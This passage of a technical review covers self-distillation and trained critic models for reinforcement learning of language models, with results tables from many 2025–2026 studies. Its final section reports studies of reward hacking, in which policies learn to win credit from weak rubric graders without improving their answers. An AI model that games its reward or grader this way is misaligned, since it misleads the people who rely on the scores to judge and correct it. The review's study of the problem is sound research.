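With λ = 0.9, the combination clearly beat plain SDPO on the 0.6-billion-parameter model but was slightly worse on Qwen3-8B. In this formula, the reward indicates whether an answer was good, and the feedback indicates which tokens to change.

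Hübotter and colleagues state that SDPO's advantages, unlike GRPO's, are "inherently biased" with respect to the expected reward, because the reward doesn't appear in SDPO's formula. If reading the feedback makes the model more likely to write short comments in its code, those comments get positive advantages whether or not the program passes its tests. Less noise can make up for this bias only if the bias doesn't push training too far from what would increase the reward.

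### Do the gains carry over to new problems?

SDPO's programming test used the same 131 problems for training and evaluation, with only some test cases held back. In *Does Self-Distillation Improve Reasoning?*, Adhinarta, Wu and colleagues (2026) repeated the test with half of the problems kept out of training. They trained each of three models four times, for 200 steps each time. The table shows the change in accuracy in percentage points.

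| Model | SDPO, training problems with new test cases | SDPO, new problems | GRPO, new problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | +18.4 | −2.5 | +3.7 |
| Qwen3-14B | +17.2 | −0.5 | +4.9 |
| Olmo-3-7B-Instruct | +16.7 | −9.9 | +2.6 |

The policies trained with SDPO learned to solve the training problems properly, since their programs also passed unseen test cases. But they didn't get better at programming in general. SDPO was ahead of GRPO on the training problems after 80 steps, as in the original study. On the two Qwen3 models, GRPO overtook it even on these problems after about 160 steps.

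This is the most direct test of SDPO with execution feedback, and it is strong evidence against the original result. The test doesn't isolate the effect of the error output, because the self-teacher's context again included correct programs when they were available. A policy trained toward its own earlier successes may settle on one solution per problem. After training with SDPO, Qwen3-14B wrote fewer distinct programs for each training problem than after GRPO.

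The pattern was similar on science questions, where the self-teacher's only feedback was a correct answer from another rollout. Adhinarta and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on one subject at a time and tested it on all of them and on tool use. SDPO did better than GRPO in chemistry, 77.7% to 68.9%, but the SDPO model trained on chemistry lost an average of 16.6 points in the other four areas, while the GRPO model gained 1.6. Training on biology, physics or materials science with SDPO also lowered the average in the other areas, by between 7 and 13 points.

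Hübotter and colleagues had found less forgetting with SDPO than with GRPO. Before training on programming, their model averaged 43.5% on general tests of instruction following, writing and knowledge. Afterward, it averaged 42.4% with SDPO and 41.8% with GRPO. The two studies trained on different tasks and tested different skills, so both results could be right.

Adhinarta and colleagues also measured the bias directly. They compared each method's training update with the GRPO update on the held-out problems, which estimates the direction that would raise the reward there. They used cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for opposite ones. On Qwen3-8B, the similarity was +0.12 for GRPO and −0.17 for SDPO, so a small SDPO step should make the model slightly worse at new problems. On the other two models, SDPO's similarity was close to zero and below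 GRPO's. SDPO did reduce the noise as intended, since its updates were far more consistent between runs than GRPO's, but they consistently followed a poor direction.

### When the self-teacher reads a reference solution

Most of the criticism of self-distillation concerns mathematics, where the self-teacher reads a worked solution from the dataset. This is the standard setup in On-Policy Self-Distillation (OPSD). A worked solution shows how to solve the problem but contains no feedback on the policy's answer, so it isn't a critique.

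One danger is *leakage*, in which the policy learns shortcuts that depend on information it won't have later. For example, when the policy estimates the cost of the plant's six-hour stoppage, a self-teacher given the answer, $1,200, can raise the probability of "$1,200" right after the first line, before the policy has calculated anything. Training then encourages the policy to state a figure it can only guess.

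In *One Symptom, Three Levers*, a review of self-distillation, Robert and Qader (2026) propose that such information is safe if the policy could have worked it out from the information it will have when it is used. By this test, the critique of summary C is safe because the correct date is in the incident report, but the final answer to a hard mathematics problem is not safe.

Their review describes a method that limits leakage by using two self-teachers. One reads only the first half of the solution, without the answer, and the other reads all of it. The training target combines their probabilities:

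$$q = p_{\text{half}} + 0.6\,\big(p_{\text{full}} - p_{\text{half}}\big)$$

If a token has a probability of 0.1 after half the solution and 0.9 after all of it, the target is 0.58. Shortcuts became more than 20% less frequent with this method.

A self-teacher that is given the answer also has no need to express doubt. In *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?*, Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026) counted how often ten words that signal doubt, such as "wait", "perhaps" and "check", appeared in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B's answers to 100 mathematics problems. This model reasons at length before it answers.

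| What the model read with the problem | Accuracy | Average length (tokens) | Words of doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 30% | 13,054 | 182.5 |
| A solution without the reasoning behind it | 78% | 12,036 | 159.8 |
| A solution with all the reasoning | 98% | 1,873 | 8.8 |

These words often mark the point where a model notices a mistake and changes course. Kim and colleagues fine-tuned the model on 800 correct answers it had written while seeing the full solution, and its accuracy on AIME 2024 fell from 54.8% to 20.2%. When they instead used 800 correct answers it had written without help, accuracy fell only to 51.0%. Since the answers in both sets were correct, the larger drop came from the style of reasoning.

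SDPO had a similar effect when the self-teacher read full solutions. Accuracy fell by about 40% on AIME 2024 and 15% on AMC 2023, while GRPO produced small gains on both. To test whether losing the words of doubt caused the drop, Kim and colleagues trained the model with GRPO but gave those words a negative advantage each time they appeared. The answers became shorter and accuracy fell, though by less than with SDPO. This suggests that suppressing words of doubt causes part of the drop in accuracy under SDPO.

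SDPO's performance also depends on the number of training problems. With 128 or fewer, it quickly raised Qwen3-8B's training scores while making its answers up to eight times shorter, but with 512 it fell behind GRPO. Kim and colleagues suggest that a model needs hesitation on new problems but not on familiar ones. This would explain SDPO's success in chemistry, where the dataset contains only six main types of question, and in programming, where the model trained repeatedly on the same 131 problems.

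Training can also narrow the range of solutions a policy finds, which researchers call *collapse*. Robert and Qader cite measurements in which self-distillation raised Qwen3-8B's accuracy on a single attempt from 71.9% to 73.4%. But its chance of solving a problem at least once in 16 attempts fell from 83.6% to 78.5%, a loss that average accuracy would not show.

### Does the self-teacher use what it reads?

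Reference solutions may contribute little to the gains attributed to them. Adhinarta and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B with OPSD and varied what the self-teacher read. This model can reason at length before answering or answer directly. The policy always answered directly, and the columns show whether its self-teacher used the long reasoning mode. The scores are averages on three mathematics competitions, where the untrained model scored 19.3%.

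| What the self-teacher read | Long reasoning on | Long reasoning off |
|---|---|---|
| The correct solution | 33.1% | 19.5% |
| No solution | 44.6% | 20.4% |
| The solution to another problem | 33.2% | 19.1% |

Giving the self-teacher the solution to a different problem made no real difference, and the policy did best when the self-teacher had no solution. The improvement came from the long reasoning mode, which the policy learned to imitate. Many of its answers contained a stray marker that normally ends a block of long reasoning.

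Qiu and Agarwal (2026), in *Privileged Information Does Not Guarantee Privileged Guidance*, found the same pattern in Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters. They then examined where the information gets lost. The self-teacher can clearly use a solution to solve problems. On problems that a model had failed 12 times in a row, accuracy was between 41% and 64% with the solution and 3% or less without it. The solution also helped the model recover when it had to continue from faulty reasoning.

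The self-teacher rarely recognized the fault, however. Qiu and Agarwal took pairs of partial answers, one cut off before an error and the other after it, and asked the self-teacher whether each was correct so far. With the reference solution in view, it flagged only 13.0% to 25.5% of the faulty ones. It judged both answers in a pair correctly 6.5% to 13.0% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing. Qiu and Agarwal counted replies that their program couldn't parse as wrong, which accounts for some of these failures. But seeing the solution didn't reliably improve the results. The self-teacher seems to solve the problem again from the reference instead of finding the error in the policy's answer.

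SDPO never asks for a written verdict, so the token probabilities could still contain information about errors that the model does not state. Maniparambil, Rai and colleagues (2026), in *A Privileged Teacher That Only Scores Cannot Search*, tested this on wrong answers to mathematics problems and to Knights and Knaves puzzles. A language model quoted the sentences that contained errors, and two models checked each quotation. The researchers then compared how the self-teacher's probabilities changed just after the first error with how they changed after error-free sentences in the same answer.

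The *localization* score is positive if the probabilities change more after the error than elsewhere. The *correction* score is negative if the policy's own words become less likely after the error. Both scores are in standard deviations and subtract the effect of reading a solution or critique written for an unrelated problem. The table gives results for a small model on the puzzles and a large one on the hardest mathematics problems.

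| What the self-teacher read | Qwen3-1.7B, localization | Qwen3-1.7B, correction | Olmo-3-32B, localization | Olmo-3-32B, correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference solution | −0.17 | +0.11 | +0.15 | −0.06 |
| Critique by GPT-5.2 | +0.75 | −0.62 | +1.20 | −0.62 |
| The model's own critique | +0.16 | −0.07 | +0.40 | −0.42 |

With the reference solution, the probabilities changed little in response to the error. The clearest exception was Olmo-3-32B on the puzzles, where the correction score was −0.41, but even there the localization score was close to zero. Averaging the changes over a whole answer also didn't reliably separate correct and wrong answers to the same problem.

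Maniparambil and colleagues argue that finding an error requires comparing the solution with the answer step by step until they differ. A critic can write out this comparison, unlike a model that only calculates probabilities, and the self-teacher can then use what the critic finds.

### When the self-teacher reads a critique

Maniparambil and colleagues therefore add a critic to self-distillation. The critic reads the problem, the reference solution and the policy's wrong answer, then quotes each faulty passage and explains in one sentence what is wrong with it. The self-teacher then reads this critique instead of the solution and rescores the answer.

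The quotation and the explanation have different effects. On the puzzles, Qwen3-1.7B's correction score was −0.62 with both, −0.47 with only the explanation and −0.16 with only the quotation. When the self-teacher was the larger Qwen3-8B, the quotation alone gave +0.21, making the wrong text more likely, possibly because a phrase in the prompt becomes easier to predict whether or not it is right. Marking the location of an error is enough for a span penalty, but a critique that does only that could make the error more likely here.

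A critique also encouraged hesitation, which reference solutions tend to suppress. With the critique, the self-teacher's most likely next token became a word such as "Wait" or "But" in 23.9% of the positions examined after an error in a puzzle answer, and in 7.7% of those after error-free sentences. With the reference solution, the figure was 4.9% in both cases.

The method depends on the critic's ability to find errors. GPT-5.2 quoted text within five sentences of a confirmed error in 57% to 67% of wrong answers. Qwen3-8B did so in 22% to 27%, and Qwen3-1.7B in 18% to 21%. In one critique of its own puzzle answer, Qwen3-1.7B listed five "errors", wrote "This is correct" about each, and then copied the reference answer. These critics were also told in the prompt that the answer was wrong, while Qiu and Agarwal's self-teachers had to judge that for themselves. Small models seem to have trouble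 locating errors even when they can write out their reasoning.

The training evidence is limited to small experiments. Maniparambil and colleagues trained Olmo-3-7B-Instruct on 320 puzzles with 4 to 8 characters and tested it on puzzles with 9 to 11. GRPO alone reached 50.9% accuracy. Adding a self-teacher given reference solutions raised accuracy by 5.8 points, and adding one given critiques by GPT-5-mini instead raised it by 5.5. With both, accuracy reached 60.6%, or 59.3% when the policy wrote its own critiques. The self-critiques took only 6% of the training time.

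The reference solutions helped as much as the critiques, although their effect on the probabilities had seemed almost unrelated to the errors. A self-teacher can therefore improve a policy in ways other than localizing errors. The two gains were largely additive, which suggests that solutions and critiques contribute different things.

This version also brings back part of the scoring function. A program finds the sentence the critic quoted and applies the correction only to it and the next 50 tokens, with a fixed weight of 3. A checker decides which answers are wrong, and GRPO still uses the checker's rewards. The self-teacher determines how much each token in that span should change.

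In a separate test, the policy trained on four puzzles that it had never solved in 64 attempts. GRPO solved one, and the version with critiques solved two of the other three, but each method had only one run.

Kara and Ersoy directed the changes at errors in a different way, which Robert and Qader describe in their review. The critic copies the correct steps of the policy's answer word for word and rewrites only the wrong ones. The self-teacher reads this *step-aligned critique* and rescores the original answer.

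The exact copying matters because rescoring compares texts token by token. Suppose the self-teacher for summary C is given a reference summary that begins "Line 2 stood still for six hours after a leak on 14 March". It may give a lower probability to C's opening words, "A coolant leak", although nothing is wrong with them. A step-aligned critique would repeat C exactly except for changing "17 March" to "14 March", so only the date's probability should change much. Kara and Ersoy found that reference solutions changed the probabilities of all the tokens, including correct ones, while step-aligned critiques mainly changed the probabilities of the wrong ones.

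On mathematics problems, their method scored 5.27 points higher than self-distillation with reference solutions and 16.11 points higher than GRPO, averaged over 12 attempts per problem. These are the strongest reported results for critiques in self-distillation. But the critic also supplies corrected steps, so the gains may come partly from those corrections as well as from more precise credit. Robert and Qader found no study that compares final answers, full solutions, plans, rubrics and error feedback using the same models and tests.

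## How is the critic itself trained and judged?

Every method that uses critiques depends on a critic that finds real errors, and small models often miss them. Developers can train a better critic, but they first have to decide what makes a critique good. Summary C, which dates the leak to 17 March instead of 14 March, calls for three abilities:

- **Discrimination:** recognizing that C contains an error and that A doesn't.
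- **Localization:** marking "17 March" as the error and leaving "six hours" alone.
- **Helpfulness:** giving advice that leads the policy to write "14 March".

A critic can have one of these abilities and lack the others. If it rejects C but marks the duration as the error, the policy may change the correct six hours to seven. If it marks the date as wrong but only tells the policy to "be more careful", the policy may substitute another wrong date. A generative reward model that prefers the better answer for a mistaken reason can discriminate between the answers but does not localize the error.

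### Paying the critic for successful repairs

Training a critic with reinforcement learning requires a number for every critique, so the problem of converting text into a number arises again. For CriticGPT, McAleese and colleagues got that number from a scalar reward model. People compared critiques of the same code, the reward model learned to predict their choices, and CriticGPT was trained on its scores. Later methods mostly base the number on a result that a program can check.

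Xie, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Language Models to Critique via Reinforcement Learning*, use the success of the revision. Their method, CTRL, has four steps:

1. A fixed model, the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Coder, writes a program.
2. The critic, which starts as a copy of that model, reads the program without seeing any test results. It writes an analysis, suggestions and a verdict of correct or incorrect.
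3. The fixed model revises the program.
4. The critic gets a reward of 1 if the revision passes all the tests, and 0 otherwise.

Xie and colleagues trained the critic with GRPO on groups of critiques of the same program. They also tried PPO, but its value model gave noisy estimates of how good a critique was. The reward depends on two sampled texts, the critique and the revision, so a good critique can get a low reward because the revision was bad.

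Before this stage, the critic learns from critiques that the model wrote while it could see the test results. The table shows how each critic affected the fixed model on CodeContests, a set of competitive programming problems. The figures are percentages of all problems.

| Critic | Solved after revision | Wrong programs repaired | Right programs broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.88 | – | – |
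| Untrained | 8.36 | 2.30 | 1.82 |
| GPT-4o | 10.67 | 4.85 | 2.06 |
| Fine-tuned only | 8.36 | 3.52 | 3.03 |
| Fine-tuned, then reinforcement learning | 11.76 | 4.73 | 0.85 |
| Untrained, but with test results in view | 11.76 | 3.88 | 0.00 |

Only 7.88% of the programs were correct at first, and the fine-tuned critic caused the model to break 38% of those. Reinforcement learning reduced this to 11%. The fully trained critic helped as much without test results as the untrained critic did with test results.

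The two training stages improved different abilities. Fine-tuning raised the F1 score of the critic's verdicts from 61.2 to 68.6, but the model using the critic solved no more problems than it had with the untrained one. Reinforcement learning then added only half a point to the F1 score but raised the share of problems solved by 3.4 points.

The critic also helped a stronger model, GPT-4o, on CodeContests, raising its success rate from 20.6% to 23.0%, and to 25.5% after five rounds of critique and revision. On LiveCodeBench, however, GPT-4o solved fewer problems with the trained critic (33.4%) than with the untrained one (35.4%).

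### Why successful repairs are not enough

Suppose a policy answers 60% of questions correctly. If a critic labels an answer wrong, the policy revises it. Revision corrects 30% of the wrong answers it is applied to and makes 20% of the right ones wrong. If the critic labels an answer right, the policy keeps it. The table compares three critics under two rewards. The first reward is 1 whenever the final answer is right. The second is 1 for a corrected answer but only 0.2 for a right answer that stays right.

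| Critic's verdicts | Average reward, final answer right | Average reward, repairs favored |
|---|---|---|
| Every answer is right | 0.60 | 0.12 |
| Every answer is wrong | 0.60 | 0.22 |
| All verdicts accurate | 0.72 | 0.24 |

The first reward is the same for a critic that approves everything and one that rejects everything. The second is almost as high for a critic that rejects everything as for a perfect one.

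Xi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Critique-RL*, observed both failures when they trained a three-billion-parameter critic on mathematics problems. The reward for the final answer made the critic too cautious, and it left many errors uncorrected, while the reward that favors repairs made it too aggressive, and it led the policy to change right answers. Under each reward, the critic got better at judging one kind of answer, right or wrong, and worse at judging the other.

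Their solution is to train discrimination first. In stage one, the critic gets a reward of 1 when its verdict on the original answer agrees with the answer key. In stage two, the reward is

$$r = r_{\text{revision}} + 0.2\,r_{\text{verdict}}$$

where each term is 1 for a correct result and 0 otherwise. Training also penalizes the critic for moving away from its stage-one version. The table shows results for seven-billion-parameter models. Each cell gives the policy's accuracy after revision, followed by the accuracy of the critic's verdicts.

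| Critic | MATH | GSM8K | AQuA |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.7 / – | 75.7 / – | 63.4 / – |
| Fine-tuned only | 51.8 / 67.6 | 78.8 / 79.4 | 59.5 / 68.7 |
| CTRL | 53.9 / 71.4 | 81.4 / 83.4 | 65.0 / 71.7 |
| Critique-RL | 58.4 / 85.2 | 87.7 / 90.4 | 65.8 / 78.1 |

Verdict accuracy rose much more than the policy's accuracy on MATH. On AQuA, a set of multiple-choice algebra questions, the policy gained less than one point over CTRL. Better verdicts prevent unnecessary revisions, but they don't tell the policy how to fix a wrong answer. Removing parts of the method from the three-billion-parameter version reduced the policy's accuracy on MATH modestly, from 48.6% to 47.6% without stage one, to 45.9% without stage two, and to 47.3% when stage two omitted both the verdict reward and the penalty.

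### A scoring function for critiques

Meng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Loop, Not Just the Page*, apply the same idea to web pages with a list of requirements, such as a cart that still holds its items after a reload. One model writes the page, critiques it and revises it. In its role as critic, it reads the code and predicts whether the page meets each requirement, and tests in a real browser supply the correct labels. A fixed formula then scores the predictions:

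$$D = a_{\text{fail}} + a_{\text{pass}} - 1$$

Here a_fail is the share of failed requirements that the critic labels correctly, and a_pass is the same share for the requirements the page meets. Suppose a page meets nine requirements and fails three. A critic that approves everything is right 75% of the time, but its D is 0. A critic that finds two of the three failures and raises one false alarm has a D of 2/3 + 8/9 − 1 = 0.56.

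The helpfulness score, H, is the average quality of three revisions based on the critique, minus the quality of the original page. The critic trains on D alone for 15 updates and then on H + 0.2D. Meng and colleagues compared this schedule with simpler ones on two benchmarks of working web pages.

| Training | WebRise | WebGen-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30.2 | 23.5 |
| Writing and revising, with no critique | 40.0 | 26.7 |
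| Critic rewarded for D only | 40.5 | 33.2 |
| Critic rewarded for H only | 38.0 | 34.6 |
| Critic rewarded for both from the start | 39.5 | 33.2 |
| Critic rewarded for D, then both | 41.5 | 38.9 |

On WebRise, two of the four trained critics led to worse results than no critique, and the best added only 1.5 points. Critiques made a much larger difference on WebGen-Bench. The staged schedule did best on both tests, which supports Xi and colleagues' approach of teaching a critic to recognize errors before rewarding it for repairs.

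### Training a critic without a checker

A developer who trains critics for writing has no such tests and needs a judge model instead. Kim, Khalifa and colleagues (2026), in *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation*, compared three rewards that such a judge can give:

- **Critique quality:** the judge rates the critique without seeing the revision. A critique can score well even if the policy is unable to follow it.
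- **Improvement:** the judge compares the revision with the original answer. A useless critique can get credit for a revision that improved for other reasons.
- **Joint:** the judge reads the instruction, the answer, the critique and the revision. It rates whether the critique identifies a real weakness, whether the policy followed the advice, whether that aspect improved, and whether the revision still fits the instruction. It then gives one score from 1 to 10.

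For the joint reward, the judge writes the four ratings and then assigns the final score itself, as in implicit aggregation, instead of calculating it with a fixed formula.

Kim and colleagues trained an eight-billion-parameter critic with each reward, then fine-tuned a policy of the same size to prefer its revised answers to its original ones. The first results column shows the quality of the revisions. The other two show the quality of the policy's first answers after training, on WritingBench and on the creative part of HelloBench.

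| Source of the critique | WritingBench, revisions | WritingBench, after training | HelloBench, after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| No critique | 73.3 | – | – |
| Joint critic's critique of another answer | 72.9 | – | – |
| Untrained 120-billion-parameter critic | 73.8 | 75.4 | 50.9 |
| Critique-quality reward | 74.2 | 75.2 | 49.8 |
| Improvement reward | 74.4 | 75.6 | 45.1 |
| Joint reward | 75.1 | 76.0 | 53.8 |
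| Joint reward, critic and policy trained in turns | – | 76.7 | 54.6 |

The untrained policy scored 72.3 on WritingBench and 39.1 on HelloBench. The second row shows the shuffled-critique control, which earlier revision experiments lacked and which pairs each answer with a critique of a different answer. These mismatched critiques gave slightly worse results than no critique, so the gain from a matching critique comes from its comments on that particular answer.

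The joint reward did best throughout, but its lead over the improvement reward on WritingBench after training was only 0.3 points. The reported variation comes from sampling one trained policy repeatedly, not from repeating the training. In a small human test on 50 prompts, annotators also preferred the policy trained with the joint critic, choosing it in 35 cases and the policy trained with the larger, 120-billion-parameter critic in 7.

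Kim and colleagues also found that a critique's helpfulness depends on the policy that receives it. When they gave the same policy critiques from larger critics, the judge rated the critiques higher, but the revisions hardly improved. Larger policies gained more from the same critiques. The eight-billion-parameter policy gained 3.6 points from a critic trained with it, but only 2.8 points from a critic trained with a different, four-billion-parameter policy. This is a reason to keep training the critic as the policy changes.

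### Critics that name the type of error

A critic for a coding agent has to follow an attempt that can run to 150 steps. *Steer, Don't Solve* (Gandhi, Xie and colleagues, 2026) gives the critic a checklist of 12 error categories, such as repeating a step or choosing the wrong tool. For each category, the critic states whether the error has occurred, cites evidence from the attempt, and suggests how to recover. It also gives one or two sentences of general guidance per error but must not write commands or code. The agent receives this critique every five or ten steps.

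In one task, the agent's editing command kept inserting a second copy of the same method. The critic flagged repetition and a poor choice of tool, and told the agent to rewrite the passage another way, which solved the task.

In the first of two training stages, the critic learns to imitate critiques by Claude Opus 4.6. Gandhi and colleagues found that the resulting critic had mostly learned to categorize errors but gave worse advice than Opus. Its advice was both correct and specific in 29% of cases, compared with 67% for Opus. In another 53%, the critic's advice pointed in the right direction but was too vague.

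The second stage therefore trains the critic to give better advice. The critic writes ten critiques at the same point in an attempt, and a judge picks the best and worst based on correctness and clarity. Direct preference optimization (DPO) then makes the best critique more likely relative to the worst. DPO needs no numerical score, but the judge must still rank the critiques. The table shows the percentage of tasks solved on SWE-Bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues, with a four-billion-parameter critic.

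| Agent | No critic | Untrained critic | After imitation | After DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 8.8 | 10.2 | 11.4 | 14.4 |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 20.0 | 20.2 | 24.2 | 26.2 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 3.0 | 6.8 | 9.8 | 14.8 |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 21.6 | 29.8 | 35.2 | 35.8 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 20.4 | 16.8 | 31.2 | 34.8 |
| o3-mini | 19.0 | 20.4 | 27.6 | 28.2 |

Both stages helped every agent. Some of the gain over having no critic may come from reminders to submit before the steps run out. GLM-4.7-Flash submitted a solution in 36% of its attempts without a critic and in 70% with the untrained critic.

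The ban on code also affects what the results mean, because without it, success after a critique can mean that the critic solved the problem. When Gandhi and colleagues let Claude Opus 4.6 give detailed advice to the agent, Qwen3-32B, the agent solved 40.6% of the tasks, compared with 26.8% with general guidance. But in 23 of 50 tasks they examined, the agent had copied more than 30% of its final code from the critic.

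Cao and He (2026), in *ExecuCritic*, take the error types from the tests instead of a stronger model. Their critic reads a program, writes a short diagnosis and predicts whether the program will pass. Running the program then provides the true result and, if it failed, a category such as an import error, a timeout or a wrong output. The critic minimizes

$$L = -\log P(\text{verdict}) + 0.5\,\max\big(0,\; 0.2 - (s_{\text{pass}} - s_{\text{fail}})\big) - 0.2\,\log P(\text{failure type})$$

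The first term trains the critic to predict whether a program passes. The middle term compares a program that passed with one that failed, and is zero when the critic's estimated probability of passing, s, is at least 0.2 higher for the passing program than for the failing one. The last term applies only to failed programs and trains the critic to name the type of failure.

This critic can be trained without a reward because the tests provide correct labels for it to imitate. Imitation works for verdicts and error types but not for advice, which has no single correct wording.

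The critic's scores also help train the model that writes the programs. Its advantage for program i becomes

$$\tilde A_i = A_i + 0.5\,\rho\,S_i$$

A_i is the usual GRPO advantage from the tests, and S_i is the critic's score after the same normalization. The factor ρ is the rank correlation between the critic's scores and the test results in that group. If the two are unrelated, ρ is close to zero and the critic has almost no influence. The correlation is undefined when every program fails, so it is not obvious how the critic could help in those groups, where GRPO provides no learning signal.

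On six programming benchmarks, the trained model averaged 48.3%, compared with 44.9% for GRPO without a critic. The average was 46.7% without the failure-type term and 46.5% with a scalar reward model in place of the critic. When ρ was fixed at 1, so that training always relied on the critic, the average was 46.0%.

The critic's F1 score for identifying failure types was 64.6, up from 38.2 for an untrained critic. Identifying the type of failure is only part of localization, because a label such as "wrong output" gives little information about which line is at fault.

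### Checking one suspected error at a time

*RLAC* (2025) trains the critic and the policy against each other. The policy writes an answer, such as a biography, and the critic picks out one claim that is probably wrong. An external *validator* checks that claim against Wikipedia. If the claim is wrong, the critic gets a reward of 1 and the policy gets 0, and if it is right, the rewards are reversed.

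The idea rests on a simple observation: an answer meets all its criteria if it meets the one it is most likely to fail. With R equal to 1 when answer y meets criterion c, the objective is

$$\max_{\text{policy}}\;\min_{\text{critic}}\;\mathbb{E}\big[R(x, y, c)\big]$$

With a perfect critic, one check would be as strict as checking everything. For the incident summaries, the critic would pick "seven hours" in B and "17 March" in C and D. Those three would get 0 and A would get 1, the same rewards as under a single gate.

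The table shows results for Qwen3-8B on eight-sentence biographies of 50 people.

| Training | Correct facts | Wrong facts | Share correct | Checks used in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.5 | 12.0 | 65.3% | – |
| Scalar reward model | 23.3 | 8.9 | 72.3% | – |
| Checking every fact | 25.1 | 3.8 | 86.7% | 438,949 |
| RLAC | 24.3 | 3.0 | 88.9% | 76,800 |

RLAC was slightly more accurate than checking every fact and used less than a fifth as many checks, but it depends on the validator. When the researchers replaced the validator's results with random ones, a four-billion-parameter policy ended up slightly less accurate than before training.

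The RLAC paper also tested a fixed critic, which wasn't trained alongside the policy. With the fixed critic, the share of correct facts in biographies was about the same (82.5%, compared with 81.7% for RLAC), but the policy achieved this by writing less, with 17.8 correct facts per biography instead of 21.6. On programming problems, the critic proposes a test that the program might fail. The share of the fixed critic's tests that exposed a real error fell from 42.3% to 33.9% in three rounds, while the trained critic's share stayed above 39%.

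### Missed errors and invented errors

A critic that reports more errors usually finds more real ones and also invents more. McAleese and colleagues made this trade-off adjustable in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*. Their critic, CriticGPT, generates many critiques of the same code, and a search selects one based on its reward model score plus a bonus for each passage it flags. With a larger bonus, the selected critiques report more real bugs and more invented ones. People who worked with CriticGPT found about as many bugs as it did alone and reported fewer that didn't exist.

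The best balance depends on how often the policy is right. Suppose a policy has accuracy p, and a round of critique and revision repairs a share a of its wrong answers and breaks a share b of its right ones. Accuracy improves only if

$$(1-p)\,a > p\,b$$

Xie and colleagues' results with GPT-4o as the critic show the effect. Qwen2.5-Coder starts at 7.9% on CodeContests, and revising with GPT-4o's critiques raised its score even though it made 26% of its right programs wrong. On MBPP+, a set of basic programming tasks, Qwen2.5-Coder starts at 77.8%. There it made only 5% of its right programs wrong and fixed 17% of the wrong ones, but its score fell to 77.5%. At these rates, critiques help only if the policy's accuracy is below about 76%. After five rounds, the score had fallen to 74.6%, compared with 78.7% when the trained critic wrote the critiques.

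A fixed formula can set the penalty for each of the critic's mistakes. In Meng and colleagues' D, the penalty is 1/3 for missing one of three failed requirements and 1/9 for a false alarm on one of nine met requirements. As a page improves and fewer requirements fail, the penalty for each missed failure grows and the penalty for each false alarm shrinks. But by the inequality above, false alarms do more damage to revisions as the policy improves.

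Untrained critics can be too lenient or too quick to find fault. Cao and He's untrained critic often approved plausible programs that failed their tests. Gandhi and colleagues' untrained eight-billion-parameter critic raised 354 errors, and 330 of them were the same complaint that the agent hadn't verified its work. Before imitation training, 19.3% of this critic's outputs contained commands with no basis in the agent's attempt, compared with none afterward.

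Even trained critics often report errors that don't exist. Late in *RLAC*'s training, about 60% of the facts its trained critic flagged were correct, compared with about 81% for an untrained critic. Real errors had also become harder to find by then. About 18% of the facts in the test biographies were wrong after training with either critic, so picking facts at random would have exposed an error about as often as the untrained critic did.

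If a scoring function uses the critic's labels without checking them, one false label can lower the score of a flawless answer. In RLAC, the validator rejects the false label and the policy gets its full reward. But the critic has then used its only check on a correct fact, so the policy gets that reward even if the biography contains a real error elsewhere.

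## How do policies exploit rewards built from critic labels?

A grader's consistent mistakes do more harm than its random ones, because a policy can learn to exploit them. *Reward hacking* occurs when a policy raises its measured reward without improving what the reward was meant to measure, or while making it worse. Rewards built from labels allow this in three ways, which the incident summaries can illustrate:

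- The grader labels an answer wrongly. It accepts "in mid-March" when the criterion requires the exact date of the leak.
- The rubric leaves out something that matters. If no criterion covers invented details, the policy can make up a reason for the worn seal at no cost.
- The scoring function allows compensation. The grader correctly marks the date as wrong, but the summary earns the lost points back on easier criteria.

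A better grader fixes only the wrong labels.

### Credit that stronger graders reject

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) graded the same answers in several ways to separate wrong labels from gaps in the rubric. They trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on medical and science questions, each with its own rubric, using rewards from one grader. A panel of three stronger models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) then checked the same answers against the same rubrics, so any difference in reward came from the graders.

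The table compares three candidate graders with the panel's majority verdict on answers from the untrained policy. False credit, or a false positive, means the grader accepted a criterion and the panel didn't. Missed credit, or a false negative, is the reverse. The figures are percentages of all verdicts.

| Grader | Medicine, false credit | Medicine, missed credit | Science, false credit | Science, missed credit |
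|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 4.8 | 3.2 | 5.5 | 2.4 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 10.3 | 6.8 | 19.8 | 4.4 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 37.1 | 1.0 | 31.0 | 1.5 |

Mahmoud and colleagues trained one policy per subject with GPT-OSS-120B and one with GPT-4o-mini. Every 25 steps, they looked at the criteria that the grader had just started to credit and calculated an *exploitation rate*:

$$\text{exploitation rate} = \frac{\text{weight of newly credited criteria that all three panel models reject}}{\text{weight of all newly credited criteria}}$$

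With GPT-4o-mini, the rate rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. The training reward kept increasing, while the panel's reward leveled off. With GPT-OSS-120B, the rate stayed between 15% and 28% and did not trend upward.

Even the starting rates are far above the error rates in the table. One likely reason is that newly credited criteria tend to be borderline cases, on which a grader's verdict changes easily. The increase in these rates is therefore better evidence of hacking than their level.

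The false credit hurt performance outside the training rubrics. On HealthBench, the policy trained with GPT-4o-mini peaked at 0.293 after 200 steps and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. The policy trained with GPT-OSS-120B was still improving when training ended, at 0.316. Policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters exploited GPT-4o-mini about as much as the smaller policy did.

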